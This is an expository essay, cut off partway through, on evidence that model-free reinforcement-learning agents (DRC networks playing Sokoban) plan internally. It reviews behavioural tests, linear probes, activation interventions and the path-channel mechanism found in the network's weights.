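# Do findings about planning inside model-free agents hold for other architectures and environments?

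## Model-free agents, Sokoban and the signs of planning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Some tasks seem to require planning. Whether a chess move is good usually depends on what happens several moves later, and the programs that beat the human champions at chess and Go found good moves with search procedures that programmers had written. More recently, researchers have studied whether an agent can learn to plan when nobody has built planning into it, and they have reported that at least one can. Nearly all of their detailed evidence comes from one kind of neural network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), playing one puzzle, Sokoban, and it is unclear how much of it applies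 to other networks and tasks.

Here, "planning" means decision-time planning, in which an agent chooses an action by forming possible future courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences. An agent that responds to each position with a learned reflex does not plan in this sense, even if the reflex works well.

### Agents with a model and agents without one

A model-based agent contains a model of its environment, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The agent can use this model to try out moves without making them. A well-known example is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero's model consists of three learned functions. The representation function turns the current observation, such as a Go board, into an internal state,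 which is a large array of numbers. The dynamics function takes an internal state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and a new internal state. The prediction function takes an internal state and returns a policy (a probability for each possible move) and a value (an estimate of the reward still to come).

The dynamics function can take its own output as input, so MuZero can follow an imagined line of play for many moves. Monte Carlo tree search does this repeatedly before each real move. It grows a tree of hypothetical moves, uses the predicted policies, values and rewards to choose which branches to extend, and then favours the first moves that it visited most often. MuZero ran 800 of these simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It had to learn its model because it wasn't given the rules of Go, but its designers built in the search, so no experiment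 is needed to establish that MuZero plans.

A model-free agent learns a policy, a value function or both directly from experience. Its network computes action probabilities from an observation, with no component designed to predict the next state and no loop designed to compare imagined moves. If an agent like this plans, it must have learned during training to predict and compare within the network's ordinary computation, and researchers have to look for evidence of that there.

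### Sokoban

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s. The player moves a warehouse keeper around a walled floor and must push every box onto a target square. The keeper moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. He can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved, and if that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, even though play can continue.

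Sokoban has simple rules but is hard to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle. They also designed some levels in which a short-sighted move is fatal. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent first has to push the near box out of the way so that it can reach the far one.

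Most of the levels in this research come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released with *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level is a ten-by-ten grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. Their agents earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. They lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. They had at most 120 steps per level. In the corridor level, a greedy agent therefore gets 1 point immediately but can no longer earn the 10 for finishing.

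Boxoban has three grades of difficulty. The "unfiltered" grade has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, taken directly from a random generator. For the "medium" grade, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a small DRC, with its memory reset at every step, failed ten times. The "hard" grade has 3,332 levels that a larger DRC, trained on both easier grades, also failed ten times.

### The DRC, step by step

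Earlier model-free networks often copied the structure of a planning algorithm, for instance by arranging their layers as a search tree. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether that was necessary, so they built the DRC from convolutional layers, which are standard for images, and LSTMs, which are standard for sequences.

First, an encoder with two convolutional layers shrinks the picture of the board to a ten-by-ten grid with 32 numbers, or channels, at each position. Each position corresponds to one square of the puzzle, and the later layers keep that correspondence.

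The encoded picture then goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit, which means that it carries a memory from one moment to the next. Its memory consists of a cell state *c* and a hidden state *h*, and three gates control what it erases, what it writes and what it passes on. In a ConvLSTM both states are grids, and the update at each square depends on a three-by-three patch of the inputs around that square:

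c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ tanh(u)

h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here *f*, *i* and *o* are the forget, input and output gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The proposed new content is *u*, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The layer computes the gates and *u* by applying convolutions to the encoded picture, its own previous hidden state and the hidden state of the layer below.

One pass up the whole stack is a tick. The DRC performs several ticks for each step in the environment, with the same picture and the same weights every time. If *F* stands for one tick, *e* for the encoded picture and *s* for all the cell and hidden states together, then three ticks amount to:

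sₜ = F(F(F(sₜ₋₁, eₜ), eₜ), eₜ)

In the notation DRC(D,N), D is the number of layers and N the number of ticks per step. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), applies nine layers of computation in sequence before each move. Each step starts from the state at the end of the previous one, so an unfinished computation can continue after the agent moves.

A few extra connections help information travel. The encoded picture goes to every layer at every tick, and a skip connection adds it again to the final output. Another skip connection feeds the top layer's hidden state back into the bottom layer at the next tick. A three-by-three convolution carries information only one square at a time, which is slow if a wall on the left matters to a box on the right, so the network also uses a mechanism called pool-and-inject. It takes the maximum and the mean of each channel over the entire board, mixes them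 with a linear map, and copies the result to every square as an extra input for the next tick. Guez and colleagues removed these extras one at a time and found none of them critical. Without pool-and-inject, for example, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same score.

After the last tick, the network flattens its output into a list of numbers and passes it through a layer of 256 units, which feeds two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for each action, and the value head estimates the future reward from the current position. Training uses a standard actor-critic method, which makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the value head estimated and less likely if it leads to less. This procedure does not require the network to predict the next board or evaluate hypothetical positions.

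DRC(3,3) is small by modern standards. Guez and colleagues listed it at about 2.0 million parameters. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it and counted 1.29 million. They report that the original team told them some of the published counts were typographical errors.

### Three behavioural signs

Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a hypothetical deep network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Rather than settle that question, they adopted what they call a behaviourist approach. They named three things that an agent should do well if it can plan, instead of searching the network for a plan.

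An agent that plans should cope with new layouts, because it works out the answer on the spot and doesn't need to have stored one for every arrangement of boxes and walls, which no network can do. It should learn from relatively little data, the idea being that the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also play better when it has more time to compute.

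For the first of these they trained the DRC and a range of rivals on puzzles with randomly generated levels. Three of the rivals had planning structure built in. A value iteration network (VIN) imitates a classic algorithm that computes how good each location is by repeatedly updating it from its neighbours. ATreeC arranges part of its network as a search tree. I2A, the imagination-augmented agent, runs a learned model of the environment forward and gives the imagined outcomes to its policy. The others were generic: a plain convolutional network (CNN), a much deeper one with shortcut connections (ResNet), and an LSTM whose memory has no spatial layout. On unfiltered Sokoban test levels, the percentages solved were these:

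| Network | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | none | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | none | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | imagined rollouts | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM(3,3), no spatial layout | none | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | value iteration | 12 | 56 |

I2A's inventors had reported 90% for it. Guez and colleagues attributed the shortfall to their stricter set-up, which used a fixed training set and an environment model that had to be trained alongside the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues later retrained the DRC and the ResNet and also found the DRC ahead, with 99.2% against the ResNet's 95.4% after a billion steps.

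Results in the other domains are similar, but the margins are smaller. In Gridworld, a navigation task among random obstacles on a 32-by-32 grid, the VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps and the DRC 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99%, the VIN 97% and the plain CNN 90%. In Boxworld, the agent collects coloured keys to open matching boxes, and a wrong choice can leave it stuck. The DRC solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps and the best ResNet about 50%, although several methods eventually came close to perfect. The DRC also learned faster and scored higher than the ResNets in MiniPacman, a small maze game with ghosts. With almost no tuning, it set the best scores of the time on three of five Atari games chosen for their planning elements. However, it had a clear advantage over LSTMs without a spatial layout on only two of the five.

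The split between layers and ticks also affected performance. In Sokoban, DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but eventually performed about as well. A network with one layer and nine ticks did worse. DRC(9,1) solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3), and also solved 80% of the hard set in under 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard set but took ten hours.

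Another test of generalisation used levels with more boxes than the four in training. With seven boxes, the success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5 for DRC(1,1). The published drop for I2A in the same setting was 34 points.

Guez and colleagues tested data efficiency by restricting training to 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different Sokoban levels, which the agents replayed many times. With 10,000 levels, the gap between success on training levels and success on new ones was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). The larger network, DRC(3,3), had the smaller gap even though it had more room to memorise. Boxworld showed the same pattern.

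Later researchers have relied most on the test of extra computation. Guez and colleagues took trained networks and replaced their actions with ones that did nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these thinking steps, the network keeps computing while the board stays the same. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, measured over five networks on the same 5,000 levels. An LSTM without a spatial layout gained nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect in their retrained DRC(3,3), which gained 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond sixteen.

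### Why behaviour does not settle it

These results all describe what the agents did. Bush and colleagues object that the behaviour might come from either planning or complicated learned heuristics that happen to look like planning in these environments. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the 2019 work never made precise what it means for a DRC to plan internally.

The objection has some force against each sign. On generalisation, the ResNet has no memory from one step to the next, yet it solved 96% of the unfiltered levels. It may plan within a single pass through its layers, or 96% of these levels may not require planning. The data-efficiency result compares a bigger DRC with a smaller one. The bigger one also generalised better when Guez and colleagues trained both only to copy an expert's moves, so its advantage may have more to do with the architecture than with planning. Thinking steps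 could help because a convolutional network spreads information across the board gradually. A few idle steps may simply give its features time to settle, whether or not any of those features describes a future move.

Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search of MuZero, a model-based agent, to a single simulation in Atari, which left the policy network to choose every move alone. The agent still performed well, and they suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, good moves like those search finds are weak evidence that an agent is searching.

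Guez and colleagues compared scores in every domain, but they tested data efficiency only in Sokoban and Boxworld, and thinking steps only in Sokoban. I would not read the Atari scores alone as evidence of planning.

### Probes and interventions

The something more comes from inside the network, and two methods do most of the work.

A probe is a simple, usually linear, classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues define the box-push direction of a square as the direction in which the next box on it will be pushed off, or "never" if none will be. For example, if the agent will next push a box six moves from now, to the left, the box's current square has the label "left". They find the labels by letting the agent finish the level and looking back at its moves. The probe receives only the 32 numbers that one DRC layer holds at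 that square. It computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each of the five possible labels and outputs the label with the highest sum. With 32 weights per label, it has 160 weights in total, too few to work out much Sokoban on their own. If the probe labels squares from new levels correctly, then information about the future push was in the activations before the push happened. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, to see how well it could predict the labels from the board alone.

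Accuracy can be a misleading score for a probe, because on most boards most squares are never involved in a push. Suppose 90 of 100 squares have the label "never" and the other ten have a direction. A useless probe that always outputs "never" is right 90% of the time. The F1 score of a label is high only if both precision (the fraction of the probe's uses of that label that are correct) and recall (the fraction of squares with that label that the probe finds) are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The useless probe gets about 0.95 for "never" and zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is about 0.19.

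Even when an excellent probe finds information in the activations, this does not show that the network uses it, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations or weights and see whether behaviour changes as they predicted. In one of Bush and colleagues' experiments, the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it takes the short one if there is no intervention. Adding the probe's weights for a label to the activations pushes them towards that label. The experimenters add the weights for "never" at squares on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long path. The intervention succeeds if the agent then solves the level by the long path. They repeat the test with random vectors of similar size, since any large enough disturbance might change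 the agent's route.

### Three different claims

Using these methods, Bush and colleagues concluded that a Sokoban-playing DRC plans internally. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on disputed definitions. If it is right, it supports the existence claim, that at least one model-free agent plans. One sound example is enough to establish this, however many other agents fail to plan.

The mechanism claim is that agents of a stated class plan by the same algorithm. One example cannot show this. Matching scores cannot show it either, because two networks might solve the same levels with one working forwards from the boxes and the other backwards from the targets. Supporting the claim requires comparing the internal computations of separately trained networks.

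The prevalence claim is that agents of a stated class usually plan. This could be true without the mechanism claim, since most agents could plan but each in its own way. The mechanism claim could also hold if only a few agents plan. To support the prevalence claim, researchers would need to examine a fair sample of the class and count the agents in which they found no planning. The five kinds of environment in the 2019 study are not such a sample, because Guez and colleagues chose them as places where planning should help. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unanswered "whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

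## What was found inside one Sokoban agent

The detailed evidence comes from three papers on two separately trained DRC(3,3) networks. Bush and colleagues trained one for 250 million steps on an eight-by-eight symbolic version of the board, which leaves out the outer wall. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the other for 2 billion steps on ten-by-ten pictures with one pixel per square. Both teams used probes and interventions to look for a plan in the activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out from the 2-billion-step network's weights how it builds the plan.

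### A map of future pushes

Bush and colleagues trained probes for two quantities. One is the box-push direction. The other is the agent-approach direction, which is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never". They took about 107,000 positions from 3,000 levels for training and about 26,000 from another 1,000 levels for testing. The probes read the cell state after the last tick of each step. Averaging the F1 scores that they list for each label gives these macro F1 scores:

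| What the probe reads | Box-push direction | Agent-approach direction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, one square | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Raw observation, one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 2, three-by-three patch | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Raw observation, three-by-three patch | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat. Its only input is what stands on the square (a wall, a box, a target and so on), and it gets an F1 of zero for three of the four directions. The three-by-three baseline does about twice as well but still scores far below the probes on the network. The larger patch improves those probes only a little, so most of the information about a square sits at that square's own position in the cell state. That information seems to include the direction of a push, because scores rose only slightly when Bush and colleagues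 had the probes predict just whether a push would happen.

However, a linear probe on the raw board can't follow a corridor around a corner. A probe might predict the next push from a network that had computed good features of the walls and boxes but hadn't planned the push. The probe scores therefore need support from other experiments.

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets, often for the whole level within the first few steps. The arrows form a map, and the order of the moves comes from following them. A plan could also be a timed list, such as "left, left, up", with a slot for each future step. The probes were designed to detect a map, so their results alone do not rule out a list elsewhere in the activations. But a map suits a convolutional network, which applies the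 same operation at every square. The decoded maps had far fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent's own movements, and nearly all of them were corrected in later steps. Bush and colleagues think the agent mainly plans routes for the boxes and then adds its own walking where needed.

In the other network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar box-direction probe on hard levels. It read the hidden and cell states of all three layers at a square and reached an F1 of 86.4%. It also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Half of the unfiltered training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer, so 50 steps is often longer than a whole solution. The researchers left out the first five steps of every level, when the plan is still forming.

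### Plans that grow while the agent waits

Guez and colleagues had shown that thinking steps raise the success rate, but not why. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The macro F1, a measure of how closely the decoded arrows match the agent's later moves, rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same improvement in their network, where the chains of arrows leading away from the boxes also grew longer.

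Bush and colleagues also built more of their corridor levels, in which a greedy first push makes the level unsolvable. They made 80 for each of several corridor lengths. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels with no thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14.

One would expect this from a planner that works back from the far end, but also if some other useful signal had to cross the board one square at a time. The decoded plans show what the signal is. In the 14-square levels, a path of arrows grows backwards from the far box during the thinking steps. Once the path reaches the entrance, the plan for the near box changes, and the agent pushes that box out of the way.

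When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the arrows re-formed along a longer route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan only sometimes switched to it. They suggest that the network may mark some routes as finished and stop working on them. When they removed the agent from the board, which never happened in training, the network still drew paths from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the plan later disappeared for no known reason. These examples come from a few hand-designed levels for each effect, with no success rates, so they show what the network can do but not how reliably.

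### Pacing

The 2-billion-step agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though this version of the game deducts 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that training favoured this habit because it gives the network extra ticks before a push it can't undo. They collected 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels.

Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage. They also tended to begin when the plan was poor. On hard levels, the box-direction probe had an F1 of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't circling. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

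A plan that starts out worse has more room to improve, so the faster rise is weak evidence on its own. The interventions provide stronger evidence. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, when the agent was about to walk a cycle, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of cases it then followed its original route for 30 steps or more, so it had needed only the extra time.

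They also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action. As they lowered the penalty for this action below the penalty for moving, the agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent in cycles, including these pauses, stayed roughly constant. Some cycles are probably accidents, since neither forced thinking nor a lower penalty for waiting removed them all.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing deliberate. The evidence for this is good if they mean that training rewarded the extra computation, but weaker if they mean that the network keeps track of what it is doing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, against 13% for a probe that always predicts a cycle.

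### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tried to steer the agent from a short path onto a long one in 200 handmade "Agent-Shortcut" levels. They did the same for boxes in 200 "Box-Shortcut" levels, where three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. They added the "never" vectors at every step, and the vector for the first push of the long route until the box moved. The percentages of successes, for interventions on each layer, were these:

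| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |
| Agent path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |

The box result in layer 3 is the clearest, because random vectors almost never worked there. In layer 1 the gap is 25 points, but results varied widely across the five sets of random vectors, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The 200 levels are also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

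These interventions all made the agent play worse, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better. They built 200 levels with a corridor that could be blocked, and the agent solved none of them without thinking steps. Adding one or two direction vectors near the corridor entrance let it solve levels it had always failed. A large random disturbance could easily disrupt an agent's usual route, but it is much less likely to produce the one line of play that solves a puzzle.

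Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on ordinary hard levels instead. At a single square, they changed the activations just enough to raise the probe's score for a new direction to a set value, and cancelled its scores for the other directions. The box then moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time. In many failures, the new direction would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so they also reported a best-case rate of 82.5%, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. Because that rate allows three attempts, 49.3% is the fairer measure of how well the probe controls a given move. The same method had little effect with the agent-direction probe, which conflicts with the high agent-path scores in the table.

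The influence also wore off. When the experimenters stopped intervening on a poor plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it, as a network that keeps revising its plan should.

Bush and colleagues looked for the same connection during training. They saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million, and each time measured how well probes could read the two directions and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. Both measures rose together, and the thinking steps reliably helped only once the plan was easy to read. Many abilities improve at once early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the interventions. It does rule out the possibility that extra time began to help well before there was a readable plan.

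### Path channels

Nothing guarantees that the network itself ever computes the sums that a probe takes. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that they could mostly do without probes. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. When they inspected all of them by eye, they found that many were already maps of future moves. One channel, for example, is active at the squares from which a box will later go right. They sorted the channels as follows:

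| Group | Channels | What the activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the same for the agent |
| Combined | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | the agent's next move, at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the agent's next move, at every square |
| Entity | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
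| No label | 21 | no clear pattern |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. Many of their maps are shifted by a square or two from the board, and in some the mark is a strongly negative value.

A rough statistical check supports the labels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the squares and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions correlated at 66% with the real activations. When they left out the future moves, the correlation was below 20% for every channel. But with the future moves included, it was 48% for the combined channels and 40% for the unlabelled ones, so the distinction between "path" and "other" is not sharp.

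Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Maps have trouble when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, and the two kinds of channel deal with this. If one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it, the short-term "right" channel is active there first, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later move. The active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel until the first push is done, and then the stored move transfers to it.

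To test whether the path channels carry the plan, the researchers set selected channels' previous values to zero at each step, so the network had to recompute them from the current observation and the remaining channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also zeroed a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%.

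The control resolves the objection about numbers, but the test only removes information that a channel carries from one step to the next. The next-action channels are essential to every move, yet removing their carried-over information has little effect because the network can recompute it at each step. The result therefore shows where the network keeps its plan between steps, not that the other 37 channels are unimportant.

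Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's moves. Over 10,000 positions, edits to the box-movement channels produced an alternative move 86.3% of the time, and edits to the pooled next-action channels did so 99.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the 86.3% with the earlier probe's best result of 82.5%, and argue that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. But the error margins of the two box scores overlap, so the main advantage of editing channels directly is simplicity. When a direction has its own channel, researchers can look up the weights that connect it to other channels.

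### How the weights draw a path

The network starts planning a box's path from both the box and the target. Because the encoder is linear, Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights with those of a later gate to get a single nine-by-nine filter from the image to that gate. These filters respond to boxes, targets and the agent. The filter for a "right" channel typically activates squares to the right of a box, where the box would go next, and squares to the left of a target, from which the box would enter it.

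The convolutions between path channels then lengthen these fragments. Taufeeque and colleagues call them plan extension kernels. If "right" is active at a square, a forward kernel activates "right" at the next square to the right, because that is where the push would leave the box. A backward kernel activates "right" at the square on the left, from which the box could have come. Turn kernels do the same between directions, so that "right" at one square can lead to "down" at the next. In a simplified version with only two directions, where R(s) and D(s) are the activations of "right" and "down" at square s, one pass changes R roughly like this:

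R′(s) = φ( k·R(s) + a·[R(left of s) + R(right of s)] + b·[D(above s) + D(right of s)] − c·D(s) + I(s) )

The function φ keeps the result within a fixed range. The *a* terms extend straight paths forwards and backwards, and the *b* terms handle turns. The network's straight kernels have larger weights than its turn kernels (*a* > *b*), so paths tend to go straight until something stops them. The real network spreads this computation over several gates, layers and duplicate channels.

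The term I(s) stands for input from the encoder and the entity channels. It is positive near boxes and targets at the start, and it also stops paths from growing where they shouldn't. For example, a "right" path that reaches a target would otherwise continue onto the squares beyond it. The network prevents this by adding a negative value at targets, walls and squares next to boxes.

The same kernels remove bad paths, because they pass on negative values as well as positive ones. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20-by-20 board. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued straight because straight kernels are stronger, turned once and hit a wall. The wall's negative value then spread back along the path, weakening it as far as the junction. The other branch could then grow, and it eventually met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced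 the activations at the wall to be positive, the network drew a plan straight through the wall.

They repeated this intervention on cases, taken from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also using negative values for other purposes. That is plausible, but they didn't filter those cases out to check.

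The −*c* term selects between competing paths. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other while each reinforces itself, so a small lead grows until only one direction stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they set the weights between "down" and "right" to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The mechanism appeared within the first 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. They also report path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all weights in four other training runs.

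### One small grid

Take a three-by-three area of open floor, with a box at A in the top left corner and a target at I in the bottom right:

```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

There are walls to the right of the area and below it. Above it and to its left there is floor, where the agent can stand to push. The box can go right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice. The following sketch shows only arrows on these two routes and leaves out the fainter ones:

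```
1. Start       2. Extend      3. Choose

→↓  .   .      →↓  →   ↓      ↓   .   .
.   .   ↓      ↓   .   ↓      ↓   .   .
.   →   I      →   →   I      →   →   I
```

At the start, the encoder activates "right" and "down" at A, where the box is. It also activates the two moves that would bring a box onto the target, "down" at F and "right" at H.

In one round of extension, the forward kernels copy "right" from A to B and "down" from A to D. The backward kernels copy "down" from F to C and "right" from H to G. Both routes are now complete, and the turn kernels strengthen the corners at C and G. In the next round the forward kernels would also put "right" at C and "down" at G, but the walls there contribute negative values that cancel them. The target does the same at I.

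At A, "right" and "down" are equally strong and compete. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. Suppose that each round multiplies "down" by 1.2 and "right" by 1.1, then subtracts half of the other's previous value. These weights are invented, but they have the right signs. Starting from 1 each, "down" falls to 0.70, 0.54 and 0.49, then rises to 0.56, while "right" falls to 0.60, 0.31, 0.07 and −0.17. The extension kernels then pass the negative value from A to B, C and F, and the first route fades.

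With a wall on H, the box can no longer move right from G, and it would be stuck in that corner. The wall makes "right" negative at H, and the backward kernels carry this negative value to G, then to "down" at D and "down" at A. If the value reaches A in time, "right" ends up stronger than "down" there despite its disadvantage. The value has to cross three squares, and each convolution moves it by one. On a large board this process can take several steps, and if the agent pushes the box before the process finishes, it may lose the level. This explains why thinking steps and pacing help, and why longer corridors need more of them.

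The network's preference for short routes also seems to come from timing. In ordinary play, a short path usually connects the box and target first and then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn paths in its hidden state, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7. When both paths were missing two squares, the agent took the longer one. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, it took the short one. The agent takes whichever path connects sooner and more strongly.

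### From the plan to the next move

Besides a route for the box, the agent needs a route for itself. To push the box at A down, it has to stand in the square above. The agent-movement channels mark that square by copying the "down" arrow from the box channels one square higher. Their own extension kernels find a path from the agent to that square.

In the grid without the extra wall, the agent walks to the square above A and pushes down twice. It is then on D, with the box below it on G. It steps left and down to get behind the box and pushes right twice. The box channels supply the four pushes, and the agent channels have to fill in the steps between them.

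The network must then select the arrow for the current move. The four grid next-action channels do this by combining the agent-movement channels with a signal that marks the agent's square, so that only the arrow on that square stays strong. Pooling spreads the remaining arrow's signal over the whole board in the pooled next-action channels, which the final layers use to output the move.

After the move, the next observation shows the agent and perhaps a box in new positions. The encoder's response to these changes cancels the arrow the agent has just carried out, and the rest of the plan stays in the hidden state for the next step. Nearly all of this memory passes through the hidden state *h*. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state *c* with its average value at the start of each step, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to *h*, the network solved no levels.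 Bush and colleagues had read and edited the cell state, but the two states look much alike in the network Taufeeque and colleagues studied.

### Behaviour that the account does not explain

Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is partial. It describes how the network finds a route for a box, but not how it decides which box to move when. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. They did not identify a mechanism that decides when to switch. This is a large gap, because the order of the pushes is much of what makes Sokoban hard. In the corridor levels, each box has an easy route, and the danger is in moving them in the wrong order. Bush and colleagues' interventions on these levels offer a clue. Directing the agent to step into the corridor worked well in layer 2, while redirecting the box worked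 much better in layer 3. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or just after it, but nobody has traced this in the weights.

The network also chooses between plans in ways that look arbitrary. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan wins, even when the best solution stays the same. Some of this might come from uneven weights like the ones that favour "down" over "right", but that is a guess. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out. Bush and colleagues had seen their network detect such conflicts and assign one of the boxes to another target, so either this ability is unreliable or the two networks differ in it.

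Researchers disagree about whether drawing paths, pruning them and keeping the strongest counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for activations that record the value of each competing plan and found none.

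## What researchers accept as proof of planning

How much that null result matters depends on what an agent must do to count as planning. Researchers have set different standards, and their choice also affects what would count as replicating a finding in another network. A network could pass one test and fail another, and a third might not apply to it.

### Definitions of planning

In earlier work on model-based agents, planning meant using an explicit model of the environment to pick the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences. A model-free agent has no such model, so it could not plan under this definition. Bush and colleagues still required the agent to predict consequences but allowed any method of prediction. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their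 influence.

Bush and colleagues relied mainly on examples as evidence of evaluation. In one, the decoded plan first sends a box along a route that looks promising but is impossible, then switches to a longer one. In another, the plan changes which box goes to which target. They describe their interventions as more conclusive than these examples, but the interventions mostly test whether a plan affects behaviour. An agent that followed a single plan without comparing it with others could respond in the same way. Evaluation therefore has the weakest support of the three conditions in their paper.

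In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues separated having a plan from searching for one. Let *z* be the network's activations at the current step *t*, *s* the state of the board at a later step *k*, and *a* the action the agent takes then. The network "causally represents" its plan if some simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, satisfies

aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) for k > t

and if changing *z* changes the later actions in the way that *m* predicts. Search, in their definition, means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. An agent that keeps one plan and improves it by rules of thumb can meet the definition of a causally represented plan without searching.

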